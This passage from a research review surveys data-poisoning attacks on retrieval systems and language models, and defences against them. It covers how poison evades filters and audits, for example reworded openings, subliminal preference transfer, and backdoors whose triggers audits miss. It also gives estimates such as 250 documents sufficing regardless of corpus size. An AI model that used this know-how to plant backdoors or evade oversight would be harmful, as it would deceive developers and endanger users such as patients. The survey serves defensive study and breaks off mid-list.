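The filter can also miss planted passages when two of them give the same false dose. Removing either one leaves the other in place, so the answer stays the same and both get low scores. An attacker who plants five documents per question, as in PoisonedRAG, creates this redundancy by default. Kumar and colleagues haven't tested their system against PoisonedRAG and call such tests the most important next step.

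A legitimate passage can also get a high score if it is the only one with the right answer. Kumar and colleagues expect the uncertainty measure to distinguish the two cases, because removing good evidence should raise the model's uncertainty. But the filter still adds 1 − s to the score, so it could remove a hospital's only leaflet on a rare medicine.

### TRIS

TRIS, a September 2026 defence by Bin Munir and colleagues, puts three checks between the search system and the model:

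- **Clustering:** a second embedding model sorts the fetched passages into three groups by meaning, and TRIS keeps the largest group.
- **Structure:** TRIS drops passages whose opening words closely match the question.
- **Consistency:** a language model answers the question from memory, then reads each passage separately. TRIS drops passages that clearly contradict that answer, unless they contain evidence of a genuine update.

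By default, the consistency check runs only when the other two disagree. In this setting, TRIS cut PoisonedRAG's success rate from 67% to 3% on Natural Questions, from 87% to 14% on HotpotQA and from 64% to 4% on MS MARCO. It added about 12 milliseconds per question.

An attacker who knows about the structure check can reword a document's opening to get past it. On Natural Questions, such an attack succeeded 32% of the time. Running the consistency check on every question cut the success rate to 15% and raised the share of correct answers by 18 percentage points, but added 16 to 19 seconds per question. That delay might be acceptable for a report that runs overnight, but it's slow for a nurse at a bedside. Bin Munir and colleagues didn't test attackers who also know which embedding model is used for clustering.

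The consistency check depends on what the model has learned. If the model has learned nothing about a rare medicine, the check can't assess passages about it, and TRIS keeps any passage it can't assess. If the manufacturer lowered the dose last month, the model may still produce the old figure, so the check has to distinguish a real update from an invented one.

### When honest passages are in the minority

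Most of these defences rely on honest passages outweighing malicious ones among those the system fetches. RobustRAG counts answers, TRIS keeps the largest cluster, and the 2025 RAGuard tries to fetch more honest text. A search about a common medicine may find a dozen independent pages that agree, and an attacker would have to plant many documents to outvote them.

*ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows how much one document can do when there is less evidence for the correct answer. The attack planted one document per question, written as news of a change. Each document presented the correct answer as outdated, described invented events that had overturned it, and claimed that several authorities now supported the new answer. Across four language models, the attack succeeded 86% to 91% of the time on Natural Questions, 74% to 80% on HotpotQA and 61% to 63% on MS MARCO.

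The test collections were much smaller than a real knowledge base. For Natural Questions, Lu and colleagues indexed only 115 to 127 honest passages for 100 questions, little more than one per question. The results are therefore best seen as a test of one honest passage against one malicious one, in which the malicious one usually won. The attack was least successful on MS MARCO, which had 9,139 honest passages. The additional honest evidence may have helped, but the datasets also differ in other ways. All four models were also small, with four to eight billion parameters.

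Lu and colleagues tested no defences. RobustRAG should work fairly well against this attack when several honest passages give the right answer, because a document that names five authorities still gets only one vote. TRIS may be less effective, since the document imitates the genuine updates that the consistency check is meant to let through.

Counting passages lets one person get five votes by writing five documents. Similarly, if ten websites innocently copy an encyclopaedia article after someone has maliciously changed a dose in it, that single edit gets ten votes. It would be safer to give each publisher one vote and count copies of the same text once, but this requires reliable provenance, which much of the open web lacks.

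No method of counting sources helps when only one source answers the question. Suppose a hospital has a single leaflet on a rare medicine. If an attacker adds a second leaflet with a false dose, the vote is tied. If the attacker edits the existing leaflet instead, the false dose is the only answer available.

The system could refuse to state a dose unless three independent publishers agree on it, and otherwise refer the user to a pharmacist. An attacker would then need to control three publishers to make the system state a false dose. The rule would also block correct answers about most rare medicines, and an attacker could plant conflicting figures to cause more refusals. The hospital has to rely on a pharmacist's review and a signature check to keep the leaflet reliable if it wants its system to answer from that one leaflet.

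## The case for tracing, repair and model audits

A false dose that gets past every check stays in use until someone finds it and takes it out. If the system gives q wrong answers a day, and staff need Δ days to discover the false dose and ρ days to remove it, the total is roughly

q × (Δ + ρ).

If a false dose causes five wrong answers a day, and staff discover it after ten days and remove it two days later, it causes about 60 wrong answers in total. Removing it within an hour of discovery would cut the total to about 50. Discovering it within a day, but still taking two days to remove it, would cut the total to about 15. An organisation can shorten both delays without knowing how the next attacker will get in, which is the main argument for building systems that recover quickly.

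*Poison Forensics* (Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2022) adds that tracing can deter attackers. Attackers soon find ways around most new defences for neural networks, and one who fails can usually try again. But an attacker whom investigators trace even once may face prosecution. That threat should deter a data supplier under contract more than a stranger with a throwaway wiki account.

### Keeping old versions and a record of answers

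Recovery is easiest in a knowledge base with versioned storage, where each edit adds a new version of a document and keeps the old one. To roll back a bad edit, an administrator restores the earlier version, rebuilds the document's index entries and clears any saved answers.

The rollback should cover as little as possible. If hospital staff make 2,000 changes a week, restoring the whole store to its state ten days ago would undo nearly 3,000 changes, including honest corrections. The restored text should be published as a new version with a fresh approval, because a well-designed publishing program rejects old versions.

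The system has to log each answer with the time, the user and the exact version of every passage it used, because old versions don't show who received the false dose.

### Tracing a wrong answer to its passages

With such a log, a pharmacist could read the five passages behind a wrong answer. But an attacker may have planted others that rank just below those five, and they will move up once the five are removed.

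Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, deal with this in a system called RAGForensics. It starts from a question and a wrong answer that a user has reported:

1. Fetch the five passages closest to the question.
2. Ask a language model whether each passage encourages the reported answer, regardless of whether that answer is true.
3. Set aside the passages that do, and fetch again from the rest.
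4. Stop when the model has cleared five passages.

In tests with three attacks on three datasets, RAGForensics missed at most 3.2% of the planted passages and wrongly flagged at most 2.7% of the honest ones. It largely avoids the base-rate problem of corpus filters because it starts its search from a known wrong answer. When five passages have been planted, about half of those it examines are poisoned. At a 2.7% false-positive rate, an operator would lose about one honest passage in every seven incidents.

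The passages RAGForensics flags are not always malicious. A leaflet that gives an outdated dose would also encourage the wrong answer. It also can't trace attacks that produce random wrong answers, because such answers have no clear link to any one passage. The tests used between 5 and 40 planted passages per question, so they don't cover a single edited leaflet.

In *Who Taught the Lie?*, Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), largely the same team, tested RAGForensics against four attacks that make a system refuse to answer. On two datasets, RAGForensics missed between 54% and 87% of the planted passages. The team attributes these misses to instructions hidden in the passages.

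Their replacement, RAGOrigin, doesn't ask a model for a verdict on each passage:

1. Rank the passages by similarity to the question and divide them into blocks of five.
2. Have the system answer the question from each block in turn. Stop when only half of the blocks tried so far have produced the wrong answer.
3. Give each passage in those blocks three scores: its similarity to the question, how well a language model can predict the question from it, and how likely the model finds the wrong answer after reading it.
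4. Rescale each score to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, then average the three.
5. Split the passages into two clusters by their averages and treat the higher-scoring cluster as poisoned.

If the first block leads to the answer "six tablets" and the second to "four", the search stops at ten passages. A planted passage with rescaled scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 1.5 has an average of 1.0, while a clean one with scores of −0.3, 0.2 and −1.1 has an average of −0.4.

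Across nine attacks and five datasets, RAGOrigin missed fewer than 1% of the planted passages and wrongly flagged at most 3% of the clean ones. Deleting the passages it flagged reduced the success rate of refusal attacks to zero, whereas those attacks still worked 55% to 97% of the time after deletion of the passages RAGForensics flagged. Each trace took about two seconds on a machine with eight graphics processors and cost a small fraction of a cent.

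The clustering step always returns two groups, so an operator needs separate evidence that poison caused the error. Both systems also start from a user's report, and an attacker could report a correct answer as wrong to get the genuine leaflet removed. It is therefore safer to withdraw flagged passages temporarily and let a pharmacist decide what to delete.

### From the first wrong answer to the restored index

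The following invented incident puts these pieces together.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Day 1, 09:00 | An intruder with a stolen account changes the dose in a leaflet from four tablets to six. The edit becomes version 5. |
| Day 10, 09:00 | A nurse doubts the answer "six tablets" and reports it. |
| 09:10 | The on-call pharmacist withdraws the leaflet. The system now refers questions about the medicine to the pharmacist. |
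| 09:20 | An administrator runs the tracing software, which flags the leaflet and a ward handbook that copied the figure on day 4. |
| 09:45 | The pharmacist compares versions 4 and 5 and phones the manufacturer, who confirms that four is correct. |
| 10:15 | Two approvers sign the old text as version 6. The handbook's editor corrects the copy, and the administrator rebuilds both sets of index entries. |
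| 10:30 | The administrator asks the nurse's question in several wordings. The system answers "four tablets" each time. |

The repair took an hour and a half, but the false dose was in use for nine days. At five wrong answers a day, the log would contain about 45 answers with the false dose. Staff have to contact the people who received them, starting with anyone whose patient is still taking the medicine.

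The administrator also has to find copies of the wrong answer, which someone may have printed or an AI agent may have saved as a note. A copied sentence often has no link to the leaflet, so the administrator should search for the false figure as well as the leaflet's name. Version 5 stays in storage as evidence, but the AI system can no longer search it. The administrator also closes the stolen account and checks everything else changed through it, because the intruder may have made edits that the wrong answer didn't reveal.

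If the IT department had exported the knowledge base on day 6 and used it to fine-tune a model, correcting the leaflet would not change that model.

### Tracing a model's mistake to its training examples

A model's answer doesn't come with a list of the training examples behind it. Shan and colleagues point out that poisoned examples work as a group, so a single one has too little effect to stand out. Testing every possible group would take far too long. Their method instead narrows the search by ruling out innocent examples:

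1. Start with an input that the model misclassified and the wrong label it gave.
2. Cluster the training examples by their effect on the model's parameters.
3. Approximately remove one cluster's influence from the model. If the mistake remains, treat that cluster as innocent and drop it from the search.
4. Cluster the remaining examples again, and repeat until only those responsible for the mistake are left.

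Shan and colleagues tested this method on image and malware classifiers with six types of attack. At least 98.4% of the examples it flagged were poisoned, and it found at least 96.8% of the poisoned examples. An older technique that estimates each example's influence separately scored below 69% on both measures in a test with small images. On the much larger ImageNet collection, the older technique hadn't finished after 15 days on four graphics processors.

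A false alarm can lead the developer to accuse an innocent supplier. The developer can identify a supplier only if provenance records link each example to its source. The method also requires the full training set and explains only the mistake under investigation, so a second backdoor could stay hidden. The tests did not include language models, whose training corpora are much larger.

In federated learning, many participants train a shared model without sharing their data, so an investigator has no common training set to search. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning*, instead trace a misclassified input to the participants responsible for the error.

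### Retraining from a clean checkpoint

The most dependable repair is to return to a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model's parameters) from before the poisoning and retrain without the poisoned data. The hospital can do this with fairly little effort by fine-tuning the original model again with the correct leaflet.

Poison in the main training corpus is much harder to undo this way. Developers usually shuffle a corpus before training. If 250 poisoned documents are scattered at random, the first one will appear, on average, 1/251 of the way through the training run, or about 0.4%. Restarting from a checkpoint before that point saves almost no work.

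Retraining also works only if the developer has found the poison. Schoepf and Foster (2024) note in *Potion* that when a developer removes only the known poisoned examples, the rest can teach the new model the same backdoor.

### Machine unlearning

Machine unlearning tries to remove the effect of chosen examples without retraining the whole model. Much of the demand comes from privacy law, which can require a company to delete a person's data. If unlearning worked, it would be equally useful for removing the effect of poisoned examples.

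Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, tested eight unlearning methods under generous conditions. They gave each method the complete list of poisoned examples and up to a tenth of the computation used for the original training, but none removed every kind of poison.

In one test, the poison was meant to lower a model's general accuracy on CIFAR-10. It made up 1,250 of the 50,000 training images.

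| Treatment | Accuracy on test images |
|---|---|
| None | 69.6% |
| Retraining without the poison | 89.2% |
| Further training on the clean images | 86.7% |
| Further training of the last layers only | 63.8% |
| Retraining the last layers from scratch | 43.3% |
| Reversing the training on the poison | 10.0% |

The last treatment destroyed the model, since random guessing among ten labels would also give 10% accuracy. Further training on clean images did well here, but it typically failed against targeted attacks, even though ordinary accuracy stayed high. A developer who checked only accuracy would wrongly conclude that the repair had worked.

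Pawelczyk and colleagues also built a more sensitive test for leftover traces. They add random noise ξ to some training examples and keep a record of it. After unlearning, they take each original example without the noise and compute g, the direction in which changing that example would raise the model's error fastest. The score is

I = (g · ξ) / (ε‖g‖),

where ε is the standard deviation of the noise. If the model has no trace of the noise, the scores average about zero. A higher average means that some influence remains. Most of the methods passed a standard privacy test, but this one showed that none had removed the examples completely.

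The team suggests two reasons. Poisoned examples move the parameters further than the same number of clean ones, so a short repair can't move them all the way back. Poisoned examples also seem to move the parameters in a direction that training on clean examples barely affects. The evidence for both reasons comes from simple linear and logistic models, so these explanations may not hold for large language models.

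Later work gives little reason to revise the main finding. *MUBox* (2025), which also assumes that the developer has identified the poison, found that results varied a lot with the type of attack and the setting. Schoepf and Foster report progress on the harder problem of removing a backdoor when only part of the poison is known. Their method lost 1.41% accuracy on average, compared with 5.68% for the earlier method it builds on. For now, a developer who has the resources to retrain should do so, and use unlearning as a stopgap, testing the resulting model for the planted behaviour.

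### Auditing the model and checking its answers

Auditors can check a finished model for planted behaviour without the training data. Neural Cleanse, an older scanner for image classifiers, relies on the trigger being small and tries to reconstruct it by searching for a small change that pushes many different pictures towards the same label. For a clean model, the change needed is usually larger.

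Text is harder to search, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 125 trillion possible three-token triggers. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026), by Microsoft researchers, describes a scanner that narrows the search. Backdoored models tend to memorise their poisoned examples, so the scanner gets the model to reproduce fragments of that text, then tests them for unusual outputs and patterns of attention, the internal weights that link one word to another. It recovered working triggers from a range of models. But it needs access to a model's internals, which customers of closed commercial systems don't have, and it can't reconstruct a trigger when the poisoning has none, as with a false dose.

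Ordinary tests can miss such a false belief too. In *Medical Large Language Models Are Vulnerable to Data-Poisoning Attacks* (*Nature Medicine*, 2025), Alber and colleagues replaced 0.001% of the training tokens with medical misinformation. The models became more likely to repeat medical errors, yet they scored as well as clean models on the usual medical benchmarks.

Alber and colleagues therefore use a program to compare the medical claims in a model's answers with a knowledge graph, a database of accepted relationships such as which medicine treats which disease. The program caught 91.9% of harmful content, with an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 85.7%. Together these figures imply that about one in five flagged passages was a false alarm. That share would be larger in a hospital where harmful answers are rarer than in the test.

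This check doesn't depend on how the error got into the model, so it can catch accidental errors as well as deliberate ones. It can only check what the graph contains, though. If the graph links a medicine to a disease but records no doses, the check can't catch a wrong dose. The graph also needs protection, because anyone who can edit it can make a false answer pass.

### When nobody notices

A defence that begins with a user's report works only if someone doubts an answer. A nurse who knows the medicine may question a dose of six tablets, but a patient has little reason to. In the hospital example, the system had already given 45 wrong answers before the nurse's report, and even an instant repair would not have undone them.

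The hospital can shorten that delay with a list of test questions. Suppose pharmacists write 300 questions about the most dangerous doses, each with an approved answer, and a program runs them through the system every night. If one of the questions covers the false dose, staff will probably learn of it within a day, after about five wrong answers instead of 45. The program should alert them to any changed figure, even a plausible one, because a legitimate update will have an approval on record.

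The list doesn't help with medicines it leaves out, or with a backdoor whose trigger isn't in any of the questions. Some harm also happens too soon for any repair, such as when the first person to ask about the medicine gives a patient six tablets that afternoon, before the nightly test runs.

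## Can covert poison be told from clean data?

Attackers can make poison hard to filter out because they choose how it differs from clean data. They can pick a difference that the usual filters don't check for, or spread it so thinly over thousands of examples that it can't be detected in any single one. This weakens a simple argument that filters can always find poison. The argument is that examples that looked exactly like the rest of the data would teach a model nothing new, so poison must differ in some way that a good enough filter should detect.

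### Poison built to pass the filters

*Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018; journal version 2022) studies attackers who design their poison to evade the filters. The defender trains a simple classifier that separates two kinds of input, such as spam and legitimate mail. The attacker knows the training method, the clean data and the test set, and may add poisoned examples equal to 3% of the clean ones. Before training, the defender deletes the most unusual-looking 5% of examples under each label.

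The team tried five filters, which look for examples that lie far from others with the same label or that a model trained on all the data fits badly. They tested each filter separately and measured the attack by the damage that remained under the most effective one.

| Task | Clean training examples | Error without poison | Error with 3% poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam (Enron emails) | 4,137 | 3% | 24% |
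| Film reviews (IMDB) | 25,000 | 12% | 29% |
| Photographs of dogs and fish | 1,800 | 1% | 8% |
| Handwritten 1s and 7s | 13,007 | 0.7% | Little change |

For the spam filter, 3% is about 124 emails. With those in the training data, the filter misclassified roughly 245 of the 1,035 test emails instead of 30.

The filters failed because they score each example separately, while the attacker plans all the poison together. A filter that flags examples without close neighbours will accept a group of similar poisoned examples, however strange the group is. Filters that measure distance from the centre of the data are harder to evade, but the attacker can work out the distance limit and keep the poison within it.

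None of the older attacks that Koh and colleagues tried got past the filters, because their designers hadn't taken filters into account. A filter that stops every published attack may therefore still fail against an attack designed to evade it.

The filters are still useful despite these results. Without a limit on how far poison can lie from the clean data, an attacker could do almost unlimited damage to this kind of classifier. The filters worked on the handwritten digits, as an earlier mathematical analysis had predicted for small amounts of poison.

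The attacker in these tests also knew far more than a real one usually would. When the defender trained the spam classifier slightly differently than the attacker expected, the filter that checks how well a model fits each example prevented much of the damage. A person might also have noticed poison that the filters missed. The spam classifier uses only word counts, and a poisoned set of counts need not correspond to any grammatical email. Its label might also look wrong to a human reader.

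Even a careful reader may find nothing wrong with a language model's poisoned training data. *Fundamental Limitations in Defending LLM Finetuning APIs* (Davies, Winsor and colleagues, 2025) shows that defences which check examples one at a time are fundamentally limited, because every example in an attack can be harmless by itself.

### How Phantom Transfer tested the filters

*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough recent test of this problem. In it, a developer fine-tunes a language model on instruction examples (questions with model answers) to make it more concise. An attacker wants the same training to give the model a hidden preference for a particular person, country or religion.

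The poisoned answers came from a language model with that preference, and the team removed any that showed the preference openly. The rest look like ordinary short answers. One converts 15 degrees Celsius to 59 degrees Fahrenheit, and another defines an API as "a software intermediary".

Draganov and colleagues used the questions from Alpaca, a public set of 52,000 instruction examples. They chose four targets (Catholicism, Stalin, Ronald Reagan and the United Kingdom) and fine-tuned four models (GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 Mini, Gemma-3-12B and OLMo-2-13B). They then asked each model 50 versions of a question such as "Name your favourite country" and counted how often it named the target. Across 32 training runs without any defence, models named the target 51% of the time on average. Models trained on clean answers did so 0.25% of the time.

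This builds on research into subliminal learning, in which one model picks up another's preferences from unrelated text, such as lists of numbers. In that research, the effect nearly vanished when the two models came from different families. Here it carried over from Gemma to GPT-4.1, so a developer can't avoid it by training a model from a different family than the one that wrote the data.

The team counts 11 defences that work on the data, including a baseline that simply deletes a random tenth of the examples. Two others, a word-frequency filter and a language model that reviews each example, came in both a basic version and an "oracle" version with help that no real defender could expect. The oracle filter could compare the poisoned dataset with a clean version of it. The oracle reviewer received a description of the attack, including its target and the signs to look for.

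The team first tested the basic filters on a conventional backdoor triggered by an unusual word. The table shows the share of examples each filter flagged.

| Data | Word-frequency filter | Language-model reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional backdoor | 100% | 100% |
| Phantom Transfer, basic version | 4.1% to 5.1% | 0.1% to 1.2% |
| Phantom Transfer, oracle version | 4.3% to 5.4% | 1.4% to 5.8% |
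| Clean short answers, basic version | 3.6% | 7.8% |

The basic filters also flagged 3.6% and 7.8% of clean answers by mistake (last row), so the few poisoned examples they caught are no evidence that they could recognise the poison.

The flagged examples partly explain this. The word filter mostly flagged formatting, such as code blocks, and the basic reviewer flagged random passwords and numbers. The oracle reviewer found some plausible traces in the pro-British data, such as "Tea. Rain." given as two examples of a liquid, and the spelling "optimisation". But these were a small part of the dataset, and training on the rest still produced the preference.

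Knowing how an attack works can be enough to detect the poison if the attack uses a fixed code. Draganov and colleagues rebuilt two attacks from Davies and colleagues, in which innocent-looking wording stands for the answer to a multiple-choice question. A reviewer given the code flagged all 1,035 coded examples in each attack and none of the 1,035 ordinary ones. Phantom Transfer has no such code to give a reviewer.

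### What survived filtering and paraphrasing

A filter that misses most of the poison could still weaken an attack, so the team trained all four models on the filtered data, giving 16 combinations of model and target for each defence. After the random deletion, the models named the target 55.7% of the time on average. The rate was 52% to 53% after the two word filters, 53% after the basic reviewer and 48% after the oracle reviewer.

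Differences of a few points mean little here. With no defence, the same 16 combinations averaged 50.7%, so deleting examples at random appeared to help the attacker by five points. Individual results varied even more. OLMo-2 named Stalin 2% of the time without a defence and 35% of the time after random deletion.

Of these defences, only paraphrasing had a clearly larger effect. A language model reworded every answer in the dataset, which should destroy any signal that depends on exact wording. The average attack success rate fell to 35.9%, still far above the 0.25% for clean data. The effect was also unreliable. On GPT-4.1 Mini, the pro-Reagan attack succeeded less often after paraphrasing (24%) than after random deletion (78%), but the pro-British attack succeeded more often after paraphrasing (52%) than after random deletion (36%).

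The team tried five more defences, only on GPT-4.1 Mini. Four of them, including activation clustering, spectral signatures and SPECTRE, look for unusual examples in a numerical representation of the text. After each of these four, the attacks still succeeded 30% to 82% of the time.

The fifth was a classifier trained on labelled samples of the same poison it had to find. It sorted examples into five groups, one clean and one for each of the four targets. It was right about 30% or 40% of the time (the paper gives both figures), compared with 20% for guessing. Keeping only the examples it called clean stopped the attack that promoted Stalin, the poison it recognised best, but the other three attacks still succeeded 34% to 56% of the time.

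### Questioning the trained model

A developer who can't find the poison in the data may still notice its effect on the model. Draganov and colleagues audited models with the pro-Reagan preference by asking them four direct questions, such as "Who or what is your loyalty towards?" Another language model, GPT-5, judged from the answers whether something was wrong.

They did the same with a backdoored version of the attack, in which a model favours Catholicism mainly when the question mentions Reagan. The table gives the share of evaluations in which the judge became suspicious.

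| Model | Standard attack | Backdoored version |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 20% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 100% | 10% |
| Gemma-3 | 100% | 80% |
| OLMo-2 | 100% | 0% |
| Unpoisoned Gemma-3 | 30% | 10% |

Asking four questions worked better against the standard attack than any filter that read the whole dataset. But the judge seldom identified the problem. It detected that someone had steered the model's opinions in at most 60% of evaluations, depending on the model, and mentioned Reagan in at most 40%. That may be enough to delay a release, but a developer who treated every suspicion as proof would also reject the clean model three times in ten.

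The backdoor hid the preference from most of these audits because none of the questions contained the trigger. Direct questioning never led the judge to identify a backdoor or mention Reagan or Catholicism. The high figure for Gemma-3 suggests that some models still show some sign of the poisoning without the trigger. That row is also the most meaningful, because the clean model was a Gemma too and the other three had no clean counterpart of their own.

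Two other audits worked less well. One gave the model the start of a sentence, such as "My loyalty is to", and let it finish. The judge flagged 60% of these tests for the poisoned Gemma-3 and 40% for the clean one. The other audit used Petri, an automated system in which one language model questions the suspect model and another scores the conversation out of 10 for how much it needs attention. With Petri's default instructions, the clean model scored 6.4 and the models with the standard attack scored between 6.2 and 7.8.

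Ordinary tests might also have made a developer suspicious. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, GPT-4.1 Mini scored 56% after training on clean answers written by Gemma, but only 23% to 36% after training on poisoned ones. The drop was smaller when GPT-4.1 had written the answers, from 70% to between 56% and 63%. However, a developer has no clean version of the dataset to compare against, and might attribute a lower score to the model being trained to answer briefly.

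### The screeners' reply

These tests were arguably harder than most real situations, because every example in the main experiments was poisoned. A filter that looks for unusual examples needs a clean majority to compare them with. Activation clustering, spectral signatures and SPECTRE all look for a poisoned minority, so the tests provide little evidence of how well they would work in a mostly clean corpus.

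Draganov and colleagues also took the representations for these methods from a general-purpose text model instead of a network trained on the suspect data. This choice could matter a lot, because spectral signatures failed on raw pixels.

The language-model reviewer was also at a disadvantage. The team had already used the same model, GPT-5.1-mini, to help remove every answer that seemed to favour the target, so it predictably found little on a second reading. A different or more capable reviewer might find more, but an attacker can also screen poison with any commercially available model before delivering it.

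The attack's success depended on the share of the data that was poisoned. In one test, 2,000 poisoned examples among 5,000 worked about as well as 4,000 among 10,000. A stranger who edits web pages can't realistically write 40% of a training corpus, but a company that sells fine-tuning data can write all of it. The attack is therefore mainly a worry for developers who buy datasets or generate them with someone else's model. The backdoored version worked even though half of its 50,000 examples were clean. Mixing in more clean data can weaken the effect, but the developer then needs a lot of data they already trust.

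The attack also doesn't work equally well on every target. The team tested 30 public figures as targets on three sizes of Gemma-3. On the largest, eight figures, including Marie Curie and Neil Armstrong, gained at least 20 percentage points. Seven gained nothing, including Pablo Picasso and George Orwell.

The attacks also had simple aims. Most tests concerned which person, country or religion a model names as its favourite. In a smaller test, the poison made a Llama model claim to be conscious in 56% of answers, compared with 16% after clean training. No experiment involved planting a specific fact, such as a dose of six tablets. That seems much harder to do through word choice and tone, because they would have to convey the exact number.

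The team didn't formally test human reviewers, and report only that the examples looked harmless to them. A reviewer who read the answers one by one would probably do no better than the filters, since there is nothing wrong with saying that 15 degrees Celsius is 59 degrees Fahrenheit, but one who read several hundred together might notice how often tea comes up.

### Judging a whole batch

Inspection may work better on whole batches than on single examples, even with a weak classifier. A classifier that flags 50% of poisoned examples and mistakenly flags 40% of clean ones would be useless for cleaning a dataset, because it would leave half the poison in place and discard 40% of the good data. But in a batch of 1,000 examples, it would flag about 500 if all were poisoned and about 400 if all were clean. Chance typically moves these totals by only about 16, so the developer could tell the two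 batches apart with some confidence.

The developer could then reject the whole batch without knowing which examples did the harm. Training the classifier is difficult because it requires labelled samples of the same poison. Without them, the developer can compare a new batch with trusted data, but honest suppliers also differ in style, spelling and subject, so a difference would not show that the batch is malicious.

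### Which poison a reader can find

Inspection works best when the harm depends on something visible in a single example, and a nonsense trigger word is the easiest case. Detecting slanted content written in ordinary vocabulary requires a reader who understands it. Draganov and colleagues also tried their oracle filters on a dataset about Israeli dishes, which other researchers had designed to change a model's behaviour well beyond cooking. The word filter found none of the poison, while the language model found all of it. But the language model had a description of the attack, which a real reviewer would rarely have.

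A pharmacist can recognise a false dose because the text contains an error. If a preference is spread over thousands of correct answers, an expert could check every one and find nothing to correct. The developer therefore has to decide whether to trust the supplier, and then test the trained model, preferably with prompts varied enough to have some chance of including a trigger.

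## How much poison is enough, and how much gets through

A larger corpus dilutes undetected poison enough to protect a model only if the amount of poison an attack needs grows with the corpus. Earlier researchers measured poison as a share of the training data, which made larger corpora seem safer. If an attack needs 0.1% of a 260-billion-token corpus, the attacker has to supply 260 million tokens, and more for a larger corpus. But if the attack needs only a fixed number of documents, a larger corpus gives no protection and may help the attacker, because it draws on more pages that strangers can write on.

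### A fixed number of documents

To find out which is true, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*. The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters, and each trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using a computing budget efficiently. The team also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each corpus at random positions, and ran every combination three times.

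Training on the poisoned documents made the models produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The team counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output by more than 50. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 it raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size.

The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens. That was 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, yet the attack worked about equally well on both.

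The team found the same pattern with a different backdoor, which made Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, switch from English to German. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%, and the attack's success depended on the number of poisoned examples. Putting many of them in the same training step made each one less effective.

Fine-tuning gave similar results. The team trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless they contained a trigger, using datasets of 1,000 to 100,000 examples. They fitted this formula to the attack success rate:

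success rate = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β),

where n is the size of the dataset and β is the number of poisoned examples. By this formula, a success rate of 80% takes about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 34 in a dataset of 100,000. (The team warns that other formulas could fit the same data.)

The number of poisoned examples needed varies with the model and training method. OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo needed between 50 and 90 to learn the language switch reliably. Changing the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters, shifted the requirement between 20 and 90. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) also reports that a model's sensitivity to poison depends on its size and how far its training has progressed.

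Further training on clean text weakened the backdoors, though often slowly. In Pythia, how fast they weakened depended on how the team had mixed in the poison. When the team put all the poison at the start of Llama's fine-tuning, the clean examples that followed eventually brought the backdoor's success rate close to zero.

Training directly against the planted behaviour worked faster. As a stand-in for safety training, the team taught the poisoned models to answer German questions in English. About 100 such examples cut the attack's success rate in GPT-3.5-turbo to below 30%, and similar training brought it close to zero in Pythia. A developer who doesn't know what the attacker has planted can't target the correction so precisely.

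These results cover simple behaviours in models much smaller than today's largest. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether the backdoors would survive the full training that turns a raw model into a commercial assistant, and they leave open whether more complex behaviours need more poison.

### When the share matters instead

By contrast, Draganov and colleagues found that Phantom Transfer's success depended on the share of the data that was poisoned. Both results can be right, because clean data affects the two attacks differently.

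Clean documents almost never contain a backdoor's trigger, whether the corpus has 12 billion tokens or 260 billion, so adding more of them does little to change what the model learns to write after the trigger. A general preference for Catholicism has no trigger, so every clean answer is an example of writing without that preference and weakens it slightly. Neither team tested this explanation directly, but it fits both sets of results.

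It also suggests that a false fact can behave like either kind of poison. If only three honest pages mention a rare medicine, a corpus ten times larger may contain no more, so few pages would contradict a false dose. For a common medicine, the number of honest pages probably grows with the corpus, so an attacker would have to write more false ones.

### What a filter adds to the attacker's work

A filter can make an attack harder by removing some of the poison before training. If n poisoned documents must remain and the filter removes a fraction f of them, the attacker has to supply

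N = n / (1 − f).

For an average of 250 poisoned documents to remain, the attacker needs 2,500 if the filter removes 90%, and 25,000 if it removes 99%. With 2,500 documents and the 90% filter, fewer than 250 would survive about half the time, so an attacker who wanted to be fairly sure of 250 would need about 2,800.

The calculation assumes that the filter removes poisoned documents at random, which is often wrong. If the poisoned documents all contain the same nonsense word and the filter looks for it, every one will be removed, and writing more won't help the attacker. If the attacker finds a kind of text that the filter accepts, nearly all of it will pass, and 250 documents may still be enough. The calculation also assumes that the documents that pass work as well as the ones removed, that the developer collects everything the attacker writes, and that 250 is the number needed to produce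 the behaviour in question.

Forcing an attacker to write more poisoned documents also makes the filter's discards more informative. In the earlier example of a corpus with 250 poisoned documents among 260 million, only about one flagged document in 10,500 was poisoned. With 25,000 poisoned documents, it would be about one in 106. A reviewer who read 1,000 randomly chosen flagged documents would then find about nine poisoned ones, might notice what they had in common, and could search the corpus for the rest.

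### From a web page into a corpus

An attacker who writes on other people's websites also loses documents before any poison filter runs. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated these losses for comments under web pages. Their measure, HalfLife, multiplies three probabilities:

P(included) = P(the page takes comments) × P(the extracted text contains the comment) × P(the filters keep the page).

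They posted nothing on real sites. Instead, they worked with saved pages from Common Crawl and replaced existing comments with planted ones.

1. Of 181,857 pages, 3.4% had comments.
2. The software that turns web pages into plain text kept 71.9% of the planted comments.
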